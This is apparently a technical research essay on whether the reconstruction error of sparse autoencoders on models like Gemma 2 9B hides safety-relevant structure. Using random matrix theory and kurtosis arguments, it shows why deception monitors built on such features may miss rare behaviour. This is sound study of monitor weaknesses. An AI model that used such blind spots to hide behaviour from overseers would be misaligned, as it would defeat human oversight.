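# Testing whether the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders hides safety-relevant structure

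## What a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers train SAEs on language models because many of the learned directions match something a person can name, such as a language, a place or a tone of voice. The sum is never exact, and in one much-studied layer of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B it misses between a fifth and a third of the variation, depending on the size of the SAE. A monitor that reads the learned directions to detect deception or other unwanted behaviour loses nothing if the missing part is noise, but it may miss some of that behaviour if the model uses the missing part in its computation.

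### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activation and written x. In Gemma 2 9B, d is 3,584. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output.

SAEs assume that a model stores each concept as a direction in this d-dimensional space. The further x extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, superposition, is that the model lets the directions overlap, which works because only a few concepts are present on any one token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey,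 gives the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. The model could write one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number. A decoder that keeps only positive values then recovers the first from h and the second from −h. It makes errors only when both features are present, and that error vanishes as the features get rarer. A purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

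The model's own directions, called the "true features" here, overlap and are unknown. An SAE estimates them from a large sample of activations.

### The autoencoder and its error

An SAE has an encoder, which turns x into a long list f of n strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a vector:

f = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one learned direction. Here, a feature is one of these directions together with its strength on a given token, and the dictionary is the whole set of directions. The width n is usually much larger than d. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + S(f), where S is a penalty that keeps f sparse.

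The main designs differ in σ and S. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a baseline that sets negative strengths to zero (the ReLU function) and penalises the sum of the strengths. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and penalises the number of features that exceed their thresholds. Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, uses JumpReLU. Its successor, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), also uses JumpReLU and covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

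The dictionary error, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. In a made-up example with d = 3, suppose the model built x = (3, 2, 1) from three true features: (1, 0, 0) at strength 1.5, (0.6, 0.8, 0) at strength 2.5, and (0, 0, 1) at strength 1. The dictionary contains the first two features and some directions that stay at zero on this token, but it lacks (0, 0, 1). The encoder gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) the right strength but gives (1, 0, 0) a strength of only 1. With the offsets at zero, x̂ = (2.5, 2, 0) and e = (0.5, 0, 1).

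The 0.5 comes from poorly fitting a feature the SAE has learned, and the 1 comes from a feature it never learned. Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so the two errors can't be separated this way.

Two numbers summarise an SAE's performance. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, which would be 2 in the example. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared length of e divided by the total variance of the activations around their mean. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the mean activation would score 1. If the mean in the example were zero, this token would contribute 1.25 to the numerator and 14 to the denominator, a ratio of about 9 percent.

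FVU depends on which tokens are included. Gao and colleagues found that at most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token of a context has an activation norm more than ten times that of the others, and that SAEs reconstruct it unusually well. A few such tokens can make the average reconstruction look much better than the reconstruction of a typical token. Some teams therefore drop early tokens, while others trim the extremes or rescale each activation, so error figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

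A third tool, the linear probe, tests what information an activation x contains. A researcher labels some texts (say, toxic or not toxic), then fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w·x + b is high for one label and low for the other. Good accuracy on fresh text shows that a linear readout of x recovers the property, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can also fit probes to x̂ or e, which helps them find where a piece of information went after the SAE split the activation in two.

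### How much is left over

Wider dictionaries reconstruct better, with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the largest with 16 million features, and found that the error falls as a power of the width. Adding a constant to the power law improved the fit substantially, which surprised them because they had expected the constant to be zero.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, saw the same shape at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with an L0 of about 60. Their fit is

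FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

This formula gives an FVU of about 0.31 for a dictionary of 16,000 features, 0.25 for 131,000 and 0.22 for a million. The dictionary has to be roughly nine times as wide to halve the part of the FVU that shrinks with width. At a million features, most of the FVU comes from the formula's constant term.

The constant for GPT-4 is similar. Gao and colleagues let it depend on the number of active features k, as exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k), which is about 0.19 at k = 60. The match with Gemma is probably partly coincidence, because the two teams used different SAE designs and prepared the activations differently. The error can also differ between layers. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, measured 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 9B model, the error climbs through the early layers, peaks around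 the middle, dips, and then rises sharply at the end.

The constant 0.186 describes how SAEs behave at widths that are practical to train. It is not, strictly, the share of the activation that SAEs can never explain. As Gao and colleagues point out, an SAE of unlimited width could place a feature next to every possible activation and reconstruct everything with one active feature per token. Its error would be zero, but it would be a lookup table that nobody would learn anything from.

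The fitted constant is less certain than its three decimal places suggest, even as a description of the curves. A component of the error that shrinks very slowly looks like a constant over a limited range of widths. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, the error fell as dictionary width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2 small activations. At those rates, a dictionary 64 times as wide would remove about 15 percent of a noise component and two thirds of the ordinary error. A mixture of the two would bend as the real curves do, even without a constant term.

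Whether a fit finds an error floor also depends on the formula. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which applied SAEs to text embeddings, fitted a power law with no constant term, a form that cannot show a floor. It described the scaling as precise, with exponents between −0.12 and −0.18. There are also often too few data points to tell whether a floor exists. Most Gemma 2 layers have SAEs of only two widths, and two points cannot separate a slope from a constant, so Zaher and colleagues could fit a constant at just six layers. They leave open whether it would remain at infinite width. Shi and colleagues likewise treat the Gemma 2 9B figure as a property of the fitted curve, not a proved limit.

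Researchers often call the unexplained part "dark matter", but they have used the phrase for three different quantities. The first is missing variance, which FVU measures. The second comes from circuit studies, which trace how features influence one another on a given prompt and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Dark matter is then the share of influence that runs through those nodes, which was 39 percent in one 18-layer model that Shi and colleagues cite. The third and loosest is the share of prompts left without a satisfying explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that their circuit graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. This figure rests on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying, and they say it is hard to quantify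 precisely. These three quantities can't be converted into one another, and a low figure for one is not evidence of a low figure for another.

### What the error might contain

Engels and colleagues propose a simple model of the dictionary error e. They suppose that x is a sparse sum of true features plus a dense remainder, and that the SAE learns only the most common features. The error is then the sum of the features the SAE has not learned, the dense remainder, and the SAE's mistakes on the features it did learn. Because the dense remainder is a catch-all, it helps to split it further, which gives five candidate sources of error.

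**Noise.** Gao and colleagues suggest that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, including some with none. "Noise" here means variation that no practical analysis could distinguish from random draws. It isn't literally random, because a transformer's activations follow deterministically from the text.

**Sparse features not yet learned.** A feature that fires on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the total variance, so learning it barely reduces the training loss. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a study of SAEs that specialise in one domain of text, hypothesises that unlearned linear features make up a significant portion of the error. This is perhaps the most worrying explanation for a safety team, because the behaviour it is looking for may well be rare in the SAE's training data.

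Some signals may be dense, varying along hundreds of directions at once on nearly every token. An SAE with 60 active features per token can use only 60 directions, plus a fixed offset, to reconstruct each activation, so it will miss much of such a signal even with perfect training.

A quantity such as the number of characters in the current line can trace a curve through activation space, which an SAE has to approximate with straight pieces. The error of each piece grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance it covers. Zaher and colleagues tested this on 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and dimension they could set independently. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. Among surfaces of seven or more dimensions, curvature predicted the error left at the largest width better than dimension did and alone accounted for about half of its variation, while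 dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell. Finer pieces still give a better approximation, so curvature alone does not prove that the error has a nonzero floor.

Curvature can also make the shortage of rare features worse. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out how an optimal SAE would divide its width among true features when using more dictionary features for each one keeps reducing its error. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common true feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), and the error on a true feature falls as m^(−β) when m dictionary features cover it. The best allocation to feature i is then proportional to i^(−γ), with γ = (1+α)/(1+β). If β is smaller than α, γ exceeds 1, and the number of true features that receive any coverage grows only as width^(1/γ). With γ = 1.25, for example,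 a dictionary ten times as wide covers only about six times as many true features, and the rest of the added width goes to reducing the error on common ones.

The SAE itself introduces some of the error, such as the strength of 1 in place of 1.5 in the worked example. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the original activations. Features can also stop firing altogether during training, which wastes width. Gao and colleagues saw this happen to as many as 90 percent of features when they took no steps to prevent it.

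All five candidates could be present at once, and FVU measures only their total. Plotting FVU against width does not separate them, because noise, dense structure and curvature can each produce a similar bend in the curve. A linear map of x can predict part of e, which is evidence that at least some of the error is not noise, but this does not identify which of the other candidates is responsible.

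### Three claims that come apart

People who worry about reconstruction error tend to conflate three claims, none of which implies the next: that the error is structured, that the model computes with that structure, and that the structure is relevant to safety.

Suppose e contains a direction along which tokens vary with their distance from the start of the document. A decent statistical test should find this structure, but if no later layer takes input from that direction, deleting it doesn't change what the model does. If a later layer does take input from it, and the result affects when the model starts a new paragraph, the model is using the structure, but a monitor for deception still loses nothing by missing it. The error matters for safety only if it carries evidence of unwanted behaviour that x̂ does not also carry. It is easy to overlook that x̂ may carry the same evidence, since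 models often represent the same thing in several places.

Researchers have observed the gap between structure and use in practice. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the direction with the highest variance at one site had no functional effect after the first token position, although an ordinary SAE assigned 593 features to it. They also describe the reverse. In an experiment on proprietary models, which has no known replication, researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a small component, holding a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small component for that of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. Neither result directly concerns dictionary error, but both are evidence against judging the importance of e by its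 size.

A monitor needs a reliable sign of bad behaviour, but the model does not have to use that sign. A direction in e could track deception closely while playing no part in producing it, and a monitor without access to e would still perform worse. So evidence about which information the model uses cannot replace a direct comparison of monitors with and without access to e. A statistical test on the activations alone cannot replace it either, because it can only provide evidence about whether the error is structured.

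## Theory: how noise and signal appear in a covariance spectrum

The simplest test of whether the dictionary error e is noise is to compare its variance in different directions. Isotropic noise has equal variance in every direction, but a finite sample of it will vary more along some directions by chance. Extra variance along one direction is therefore evidence of structure only if it is larger than chance would plausibly produce. Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, predicts how large these chance differences are and how strong a signal must be to stand out from them.

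### Why noise has unequal eigenvalues

Suppose a researcher collects n error vectors e₁, …, eₙ with d coordinates each, and subtracts their mean. (Earlier, n was the width of the dictionary. From here on it counts samples.) The sample covariance matrix is

Σ̂ = (e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ + … + eₙeₙᵀ) / n

For any vector v of length 1, vᵀΣ̂v is the variance of the sample along v. The first eigenvector of Σ̂ is the direction along which this variance is largest, the second is the direction of largest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on for all d eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector, and the list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises the data using the first few eigenvectors.

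If the errors are isotropic noise with variance σ², the true covariance matrix is σ²I, and all d of its eigenvalues equal σ². The sample eigenvalues are much more spread out. *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis* (Johnstone, 2001) gives an example with ten noise vectors in ten dimensions, where every coordinate is independent and has variance 1. In one random draw, the largest sample eigenvalue was 3.07 and the smallest was 0.003.

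The spread comes from searching over directions. If the researcher picks a direction before seeing the data, the sample variance along it has a standard error of σ²√(2/n) for Gaussian noise, which is about 0.3 percent of the true value when n is 247,000. But the first eigenvector is the direction with the largest variance in this particular sample. With 3,584 dimensions to search, that largest sample variance is about 26 percent above the true value.

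The entries of Σ̂ also explain this spread. Each off-diagonal entry should be zero but is off by roughly σ²/√n. These errors are tiny, but with d = 3,584 there are more than six million of them, and along some directions they add up. A symmetric random matrix with entries of that size has eigenvalues as large as about 2σ²√(d/n). The spread therefore depends on the ratio of d to n, so even a very large sample can be small relative to the number of dimensions.

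### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Write c = d/n. Marcenko and Pastur (1967), in *Distribution of Eigenvalues for Some Sets of Random Matrices*, worked out what the histogram of eigenvalues converges to when d and n both grow and their ratio stays fixed. For isotropic noise with c at most 1, the limit has density

f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πcσ²λ)

between the two edges

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √c)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √c)²

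and zero density outside them. Statisticians call the eigenvalues between the edges the bulk. (If there are fewer samples than dimensions, Σ̂ also has d − n eigenvalues equal to zero.)

The formula in the original paper looks different because it describes a sum of projections onto random directions, each multiplied by a number τ, and its c is n/d, the inverse of the c used here. Setting τ = σ²d/n makes its edges, τ(1 ± √c)², equal to the ones above.

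Johnstone and Paul (2018), in their review *PCA in High Dimensions*, explain that the same limit holds for non-Gaussian noise if its coordinates are independent, have equal variance and meet a mild condition on their tails. The samples must also be independent of one another, but neighbouring tokens in a document are not.

Suppose a researcher has 247,000 independent 3,584-dimensional error vectors from Gemma 2 9B, with σ² = 1. Then c is about 0.0145 and √c about 0.12, which puts the edges at 0.77 and 1.26. A direction with 20 percent more sample variance than average is therefore consistent with noise alone. More data narrows the bulk slowly, because the distance between the edges is 4σ²√c and halving it takes four times as many samples. With 10 million samples, the edges are still at 0.96 and 1.04.

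The law describes the whole histogram, so it leaves open exactly where the single largest eigenvalue falls. A test needs to know this, because otherwise an eigenvalue slightly above λ₊ could be either a signal or a fluctuation. Johnstone proved that for real Gaussian noise the largest eigenvalue is approximately

λ₊ + σ² n^(−2/3) (1 + √c)^(4/3) c^(−1/6) × W

where W is a random number from the Tracy–Widom distribution, a lopsided curve with mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27. In the example, the factor multiplying W is only 0.0006. The 99th percentile of W is 2.02, so pure noise produces an eigenvalue above about 1.257 in one sample out of a hundred. The upper edge is 1.255, so the cutoff is very sharp. The approximation also works for surprisingly small matrices. In Johnstone's simulations it was already quite good at the usual significance levels for five samples in five dimensions.

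Johnstone tried the test on 162 recordings of a speech sound, each measured at 256 frequencies. Three eigenvalues were clearly separate from the rest. The fourth was harder to judge by eye, but its value was 3,447, above the 99th percentile for noise of 1,768, and the same argument applied to each eigenvalue down to the twelfth. Johnstone concluded that the data depart from equal variances, which is a weaker claim than that twelve directions are meaningful. Similarly, an eigenvalue of dictionary error above the cutoff is evidence against the very specific hypothesis of isotropic noise, but doesn't establish that its direction is meaningful.

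### Adding a signal

To ask what the test can detect, we need a model of noise with something in it. Johnstone's 2001 paper introduced the usual one, the spiked covariance model, which adds a few directions of extra variance to isotropic noise:

Σ = σ²I + θ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + θₖuₖuₖᵀ

Each u is a unit vector perpendicular to the others, and each θ is the variance along it in excess of the noise, so the total variance along u is σ² + θ. The number of spikes k stays small while d and n grow.

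One might expect a stronger spike to produce a steadily larger top eigenvalue, starting from the noise edge. What happens instead is that weak spikes have no effect on it at all in the limit. The detection threshold is

θ = σ²√c

Below it, the largest eigenvalue sits at λ₊ and fluctuates just as it would for pure noise, and the first eigenvector is asymptotically perpendicular to u. Above it, one eigenvalue separates from the bulk and settles at

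(σ² + θ)(1 + cσ²/θ)

The squared overlap between its eigenvector and u, meaning the squared cosine of the angle between them, is

(1 − cσ⁴/θ²) / (1 + cσ²/θ)

This change of behaviour is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved it for complex-valued Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, and conjectured that real data has the same threshold. The real case matters here because activations are real-valued. Paul (2007) covered real Gaussian data in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* and established the matching transition for the eigenvectors. Baik and Silverstein extended the eigenvalue limits to a general class of samples that need not be Gaussian in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*.

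In the running example the threshold is about 0.12, and the formulas give these values:

| Excess variance θ | True variance along u | Largest sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.255 (the noise edge) | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 1.261 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.287 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.544 | 0.92 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.029 | 0.97 |

At θ = 0.2 the top eigenvalue is near 1.29, with a standard deviation of about 0.003 for Gaussian data, so the test would detect the signal essentially every time. But a squared overlap of 0.59 means that the top eigenvector is about 40 degrees away from the signal's true direction. The researcher would know there is a signal but have a fairly poor estimate of its direction, which matters if the next step is to interpret that direction or delete it from the model.

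The eigenvalue also overstates the signal. Subtracting the noise variance from 1.287 gives an estimate of 0.287 for θ, which is more than 40 percent too high. When σ² is known, solving the position formula for θ corrects this bias, but there is no similar correction for the error in the direction.

### Where the formulas come from

Baik and colleagues wrote that the critical value came from the details of their computation and that they did not yet have an intuitive explanation for it. Johnstone and Paul's derivation provides one and needs little more than high-school algebra once the matrix is in the right form.

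With a single spike, we can rotate the coordinates so that u is the first axis and the other d − 1 axes line up with the eigenvectors of the sample noise in those dimensions. In these coordinates, Σ̂ has non-zero entries only in its first row, first column and diagonal. The top-left entry is the sample variance along u, which is close to σ² + θ. The rest of the diagonal holds the noise eigenvalues λ₂, …, λ_d, which follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. The remaining non-zero entries, b₂, …, b_d, are chance correlations between the signal direction and each noise direction. Each bⱼ has mean zero and variance (σ² + θ)λⱼ/n.

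An eigenvalue x of a matrix like this satisfies

x = (variance along u) + b₂²/(x − λ₂) + … + b_d²/(x − λ_d)

Every term after the first is of order 1/n, so with only a few dimensions these terms vanish as n grows, and x converges to the true variance. With d dimensions there are d − 1 such terms, and their total is of order d/n = c, which depends on the ratio of dimensions to samples, not on n alone. Each chance correlation raises the top eigenvalue slightly, and the combined effect of thousands is noticeable. Replacing the sum by its average over the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the position formula.

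The threshold is easiest to see by multiplying that formula out:

σ² + cσ² + θ + cσ⁴/θ

The term θ is the signal's contribution, and cσ⁴/θ comes from the noise. As the signal weakens, θ falls and cσ⁴/θ grows. Their sum is smallest at θ = σ²√c. At that point the whole expression equals σ²(1 + √c)², which is the upper edge of the noise. For a weaker signal, the eigenvalue equation has no solution above the edge.

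The overlap has a similar explanation. If the true θ rises slightly, the top sample eigenvalue should rise by the same amount when its eigenvector lies along u, and should not move when its eigenvector is perpendicular to u. The slope of the position formula with respect to θ should therefore be related to the overlap. That slope is 1 − cσ⁴/θ², which is the numerator of the overlap formula. It is zero at the threshold and approaches 1 for strong signals. The denominator is the ratio of the sample eigenvalue to the true variance along u.

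These results describe the limit of large d and n. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that for any fixed d and n, the probability that the top eigenvector loses its relation to the signal increases gradually, without a sharp transition. In the example, the position formula reaches the 99 percent cutoff for noise once a spike's θ is about 0.133, a tenth above the threshold. At that strength the squared overlap is only about 0.16.

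A signal below the threshold can sometimes be detected. Johnstone and Paul describe work by Onatski and others on tests that use all the eigenvalues together. Below the threshold, a test based on the largest eigenvalue has no power, meaning that it gives a positive result no more often than it would for noise alone. The likelihood-ratio test on the full spectrum does better than chance, and its power approaches 1 as the signal approaches the threshold. Tests that use all the eigenvalues still need an accurate model of the noise, probably more so than the largest-eigenvalue test, because they rely on slight shifts inside the bulk.

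Knowing the direction in advance helps far more, because most of the difficulty comes from searching for it. In the example, three standard errors of the sample variance along a fixed u are less than 0.01, whereas the threshold is 0.12 when the researcher has to find u from the same data.

### Two versions of the threshold

Recent papers on neural networks give the detection threshold in two forms that look contradictory. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026), a study of network weights, uses θ > σ²√c. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026), a thesis that applies random matrix theory to activations, uses θ > σ²(1 + √c), as does the shorter account in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026).

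The total variance along u is the excess plus σ², the variance the noise already has along u. Requiring the total to exceed σ²(1 + √c) is therefore the same as requiring the excess to exceed σ²√c. Much of the mathematical literature uses the total, often writing it as ℓ and setting σ² = 1, which makes the threshold 1 + √c. Ettori defines θ as the excess in the same spiked model, but derives the threshold from a position formula in which θ is the total variance in units of σ². The printed condition is therefore wrong for θ as the thesis defines it.

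The thesis makes a separate mistake in describing its condition as equivalent to the true variance exceeding the noise edge λ₊. In the example, the noise bulk extends to 1.26, but the true variance only needs to exceed 1.12 because chance correlations with the noise raise the sample eigenvalue above the edge.

Neither error much affects Ettori's compression method, which compares sample eigenvalues with λ₊ and never uses the threshold for θ. But using the wrong threshold in a power calculation would be a serious mistake. Someone who required an excess of 1.12 instead of 0.12 would conclude that the test misses a spike of θ = 1, although it detects that spike easily and recovers its direction almost perfectly.

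An eigenvalue well above the edge of the bulk is evidence of a departure from isotropic noise, but the theory does not support the habit of calling everything inside the bulk noise, as Ettori does. Pure noise gives a bulk with no outliers, but so does noise with any number of spikes that are individually too weak to produce an outlier, as long as there are few of them compared with d.

### How strong a rare feature has to be

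The thresholds so far are in terms of variance, which is an awkward measure for the features a safety team worries about, because a feature that is very strong on a few tokens and absent from the rest has little variance overall.

Suppose the dictionary error is isotropic noise on most tokens, and that with probability p a missing feature also fires, adding a vector of length a along u. The extra variance along u is p(1 − p)a², or about pa² for small p. Setting θ = pa² in the detection threshold gives

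pa² > σ²√(d/n)

The typical length of a noise vector is σ√d, so it is natural to measure the feature against that. If r is the ratio a/(σ√d), the condition becomes

r > 1 / (√p × (nd)^(1/4))

A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 is visible with 247,000 samples only if r is at least 1.8, which means the feature is almost twice as long as the typical error. With 10 million samples, r must be at least about 0.7. With the smaller sample, a feature a tenth as long as the typical error becomes visible once it fires on about one token in 300.

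A requirement of 1.8 is very demanding. If a feature met it, the squared error would be more than four times its usual size on tokens where the feature fires. A researcher could probably find such a feature by sorting tokens by error length, without random matrix theory.

The strength required for detection falls only with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. Detecting a feature with r = 0.1 that fires on one token in 100,000 would take about 28 billion independent samples. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of p, so if the feature fires on one token in a million, detecting it would take about 2.8 trillion.

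The fourth root arises because collecting ten times as many tokens gives ten times as many firings, but also ten times as many tokens on which the feature is absent. At a given strength r, the number of firings needed is √(n/d)/r², which rises with the square root of n. A feature with the same length as the typical error needs about 8 firings among 247,000 samples and about 53 among 10 million. The larger sample improves the test only because the actual number of firings grows faster than the number needed, in proportion to n.

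These calculations are somewhat optimistic for the rarest features, because they use the expected number of firings. A feature with a firing rate of one in 100,000 fires 2.5 times on average in a sample of 247,000. If it has r = 1.8, it needs to fire at least three times to cross the threshold, which happens in about 45 percent of samples. In about 8 percent of samples, it doesn't fire at all.

The same problem appears in a formula from Johnstone and Yang (2018), *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*. A non-Gaussian signal leaves the outlier's limiting position and its overlap with u unchanged, but it adds a term to the outlier's fluctuations that depends on the signal's fourth cumulant, a measure of how heavy its tails are. For a rare feature this cumulant is roughly θ²/p, which is very large. With θ = 0.2 and p = 1 in 100,000, the standard deviation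 of the eigenvalue in the running example rises from about 0.003 to about 0.08, more than twice the distance between the outlier and the noise edge. The theorem assumes many firings, so 0.08 is only a rough guide when there are two or three, but it suggests that detection at this frequency is largely luck.

This is a serious limitation for safety work. A model that behaves badly on a small fraction of inputs could still do so many times a day in a widely used product, and the directions associated with that behaviour might hardly fire on an ordinary sample of web text. An SAE is also most likely to leave these directions in its error because they are rare. The absence of outliers in the error spectrum on ordinary text should therefore be very weak evidence that no such direction exists.

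A team can lower the required strength by changing the sample. If it can write prompts that raise the feature's frequency from one token in 100,000 to one in 100, the required strength falls by a factor of about 32, from 1.8 times the typical error to about 6 percent of it, with the same 247,000 samples. This only works for behaviour the team already knows how to provoke. In that case, the team can usually label the tokens too, and use those labels to train a linear probe instead of finding the direction from its variance.

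## Theory: structure that a covariance spectrum cannot show

A covariance spectrum can miss other structure besides rare features. An error made up entirely of features the SAE never learned can have nearly the same variance in every direction, and some kinds of structure do not affect the covariance at all.

### An error made of nothing but features

Suppose the dictionary error contains no noise and is simply a sum of features, like the activations in the additive model that Shi and colleagues describe. It consists of 100,000 unlearned features, independent of one another and equally strong, with random directions in 3,584 dimensions. If each has variance θ, the true covariance matrix of the error is

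Σ = θ(u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + … + uₘuₘᵀ), with m = 100,000

Apart from scale, this is the formula for a sample covariance matrix with feature directions in place of data vectors, so the Marchenko–Pastur law applies with d/m in place of d/n. Here d/m is about 0.036 and its square root about 0.19, so the eigenvalues lie between 0.66 and 1.41 times their mean. The range narrows to 0.88–1.12 with a million features and 0.96–1.04 with ten million. The sum of the features the SAE has missed therefore looks more like isotropic noise as their number grows.

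None of the 100,000 features produces an outlier, because each adds only 0.036 times the average variance along its own direction, which is below the detection threshold of 0.12 for 247,000 samples.

Sampling spreads the eigenvalues further. With 247,000 samples, the error made of features would have eigenvalues between about 0.61 and 1.51, compared with 0.77 and 1.26 for isotropic noise. A strict test would detect the difference. But isotropic noise with only 71,000 independent samples has almost the same range, 0.60 to 1.50. Since neighbouring tokens are not independent, a researcher could easily conclude that the data are noise with a smaller effective sample size. Collecting more tokens would help, because the range for isotropic noise keeps shrinking while the range for the features never gets narrower than 0.66 to 1.41. But more tokens still wouldn't rule out noise with mildly unequal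 variances, which is more plausible than isotropic noise.

The example assumes that the unlearned features are equally strong, which is unrealistic. Gao and colleagues found that the mean squared strength of the features their SAEs learned on GPT-2 small varies widely, with its logarithm roughly following a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. If unlearned features varied as much, the strongest might well produce outliers in the spectrum. But training favours strong features, so the ones left in the error are probably weaker and more alike. The example shows that an error full of features can have a featureless spectrum, but it doesn't establish that real errors are like this.

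Plotting the error along a few random directions doesn't help either. Each random projection mixes a little of every feature, and sums of many small independent terms tend towards a Gaussian. According to *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008), most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look close to Gaussian whatever the data's structure, if the data vectors have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular to one another. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) suggests that this is why Gaussian models often fit data in one to three dimensions but rarely fit high-dimensional data.

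### Little variance, heavy tails

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, −2 for a fair coin, and can be in the hundreds for a quantity that is usually near zero but occasionally very large.

Suppose each of the 100,000 features fires on one token in a thousand, always at the same strength. The excess kurtosis is then about 0.03 along a random direction and about 1.2 along a feature's own direction, although the variance along the feature's direction is less than 4 percent above average.

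The contrast is larger for a single rare feature in Gaussian noise. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every direction, and the feature fires on one token in 10,000, adding a vector of length 20 along u. The feature adds pa² = 0.0001 × 400 = 0.04 to the variance along u. This is a third of the detection threshold with 247,000 samples, so the largest eigenvalue does not reveal the feature. The feature also adds about pa⁴ = 0.0001 × 160,000 = 16 to the fourth cumulant. Dividing by the squared variance, 1.04², gives an excess kurtosis of about 15 along u. The standard error of this statistic is about 0.01 for Gaussian data, so measuring it along u would easily reveal the feature.

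### Why the direction is hard to find

The difficulty is that u is unknown, and the excess kurtosis falls off quickly away from it. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, give an exact formula for this dilution. Tilt the direction by an angle φ from u into the Gaussian noise, and the excess kurtosis is multiplied by λ², where

λ = v cos²φ / (v cos²φ + sin²φ)

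and v is the variance along u relative to the noise. In the example, 15 falls to about 3.8 at 45 degrees, 1.0 at 60 degrees and 0.015 at 80 degrees. A random direction in 3,584 dimensions is typically 89 degrees from u, where the excess kurtosis is about one millionth. That is ten thousand times smaller than the standard error, so an algorithm that starts there and climbs towards higher kurtosis has almost nothing to follow.

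Restarting from many random directions does not solve this problem, because Auddy and Yuan (2023) calculate in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* that the number of restarts needed to begin at a useful angle grows exponentially with the dimension.

Even a perfect search could return the wrong answer, because noise also has directions of high sample kurtosis. If the 247,000 error vectors were pure Gaussian noise, the projection of any one of them onto its own direction would be its full length, about 60. Since 60⁴ is about 13 million, that single vector would add about 52 to the fourth moment when averaged over the sample. The excess kurtosis along an arbitrary token's direction would therefore be about 50, higher than the real feature's 15. This spurious value is roughly d²/n, so bringing it below 15 would take around a million samples.

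Auddy and Yuan proved a general version of this for data built from independent non-Gaussian sources. If n is below some constant times d², the direction with the highest sample kurtosis is, in the limit, perpendicular to every true source direction. They also found an estimator that needs only about d samples, but it has to evaluate up to 9^d directions, a number with more than 3,400 digits when d = 3,584. It may also work poorly for rare features, because it limits the influence of extreme values and a feature that fires 25 times in 247,000 tokens is itself a handful of extreme values.

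*Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) studies how many samples are needed to detect a single non-Gaussian direction in d-dimensional data whose covariance is exactly the identity. With unlimited computing power, about d samples are enough, but a broad class of efficient algorithms needs about d². This lower bound covers low-degree polynomials. Extending it to every efficient algorithm requires a conjecture whose general form now has counterexamples, according to *Low-degree hardness rules out eigenvalue tests but not eigenvector tests* (Chen and Li, 2026). The d² figure is therefore good evidence about familiar methods, but it does not prove that every efficient algorithm needs that many samples.

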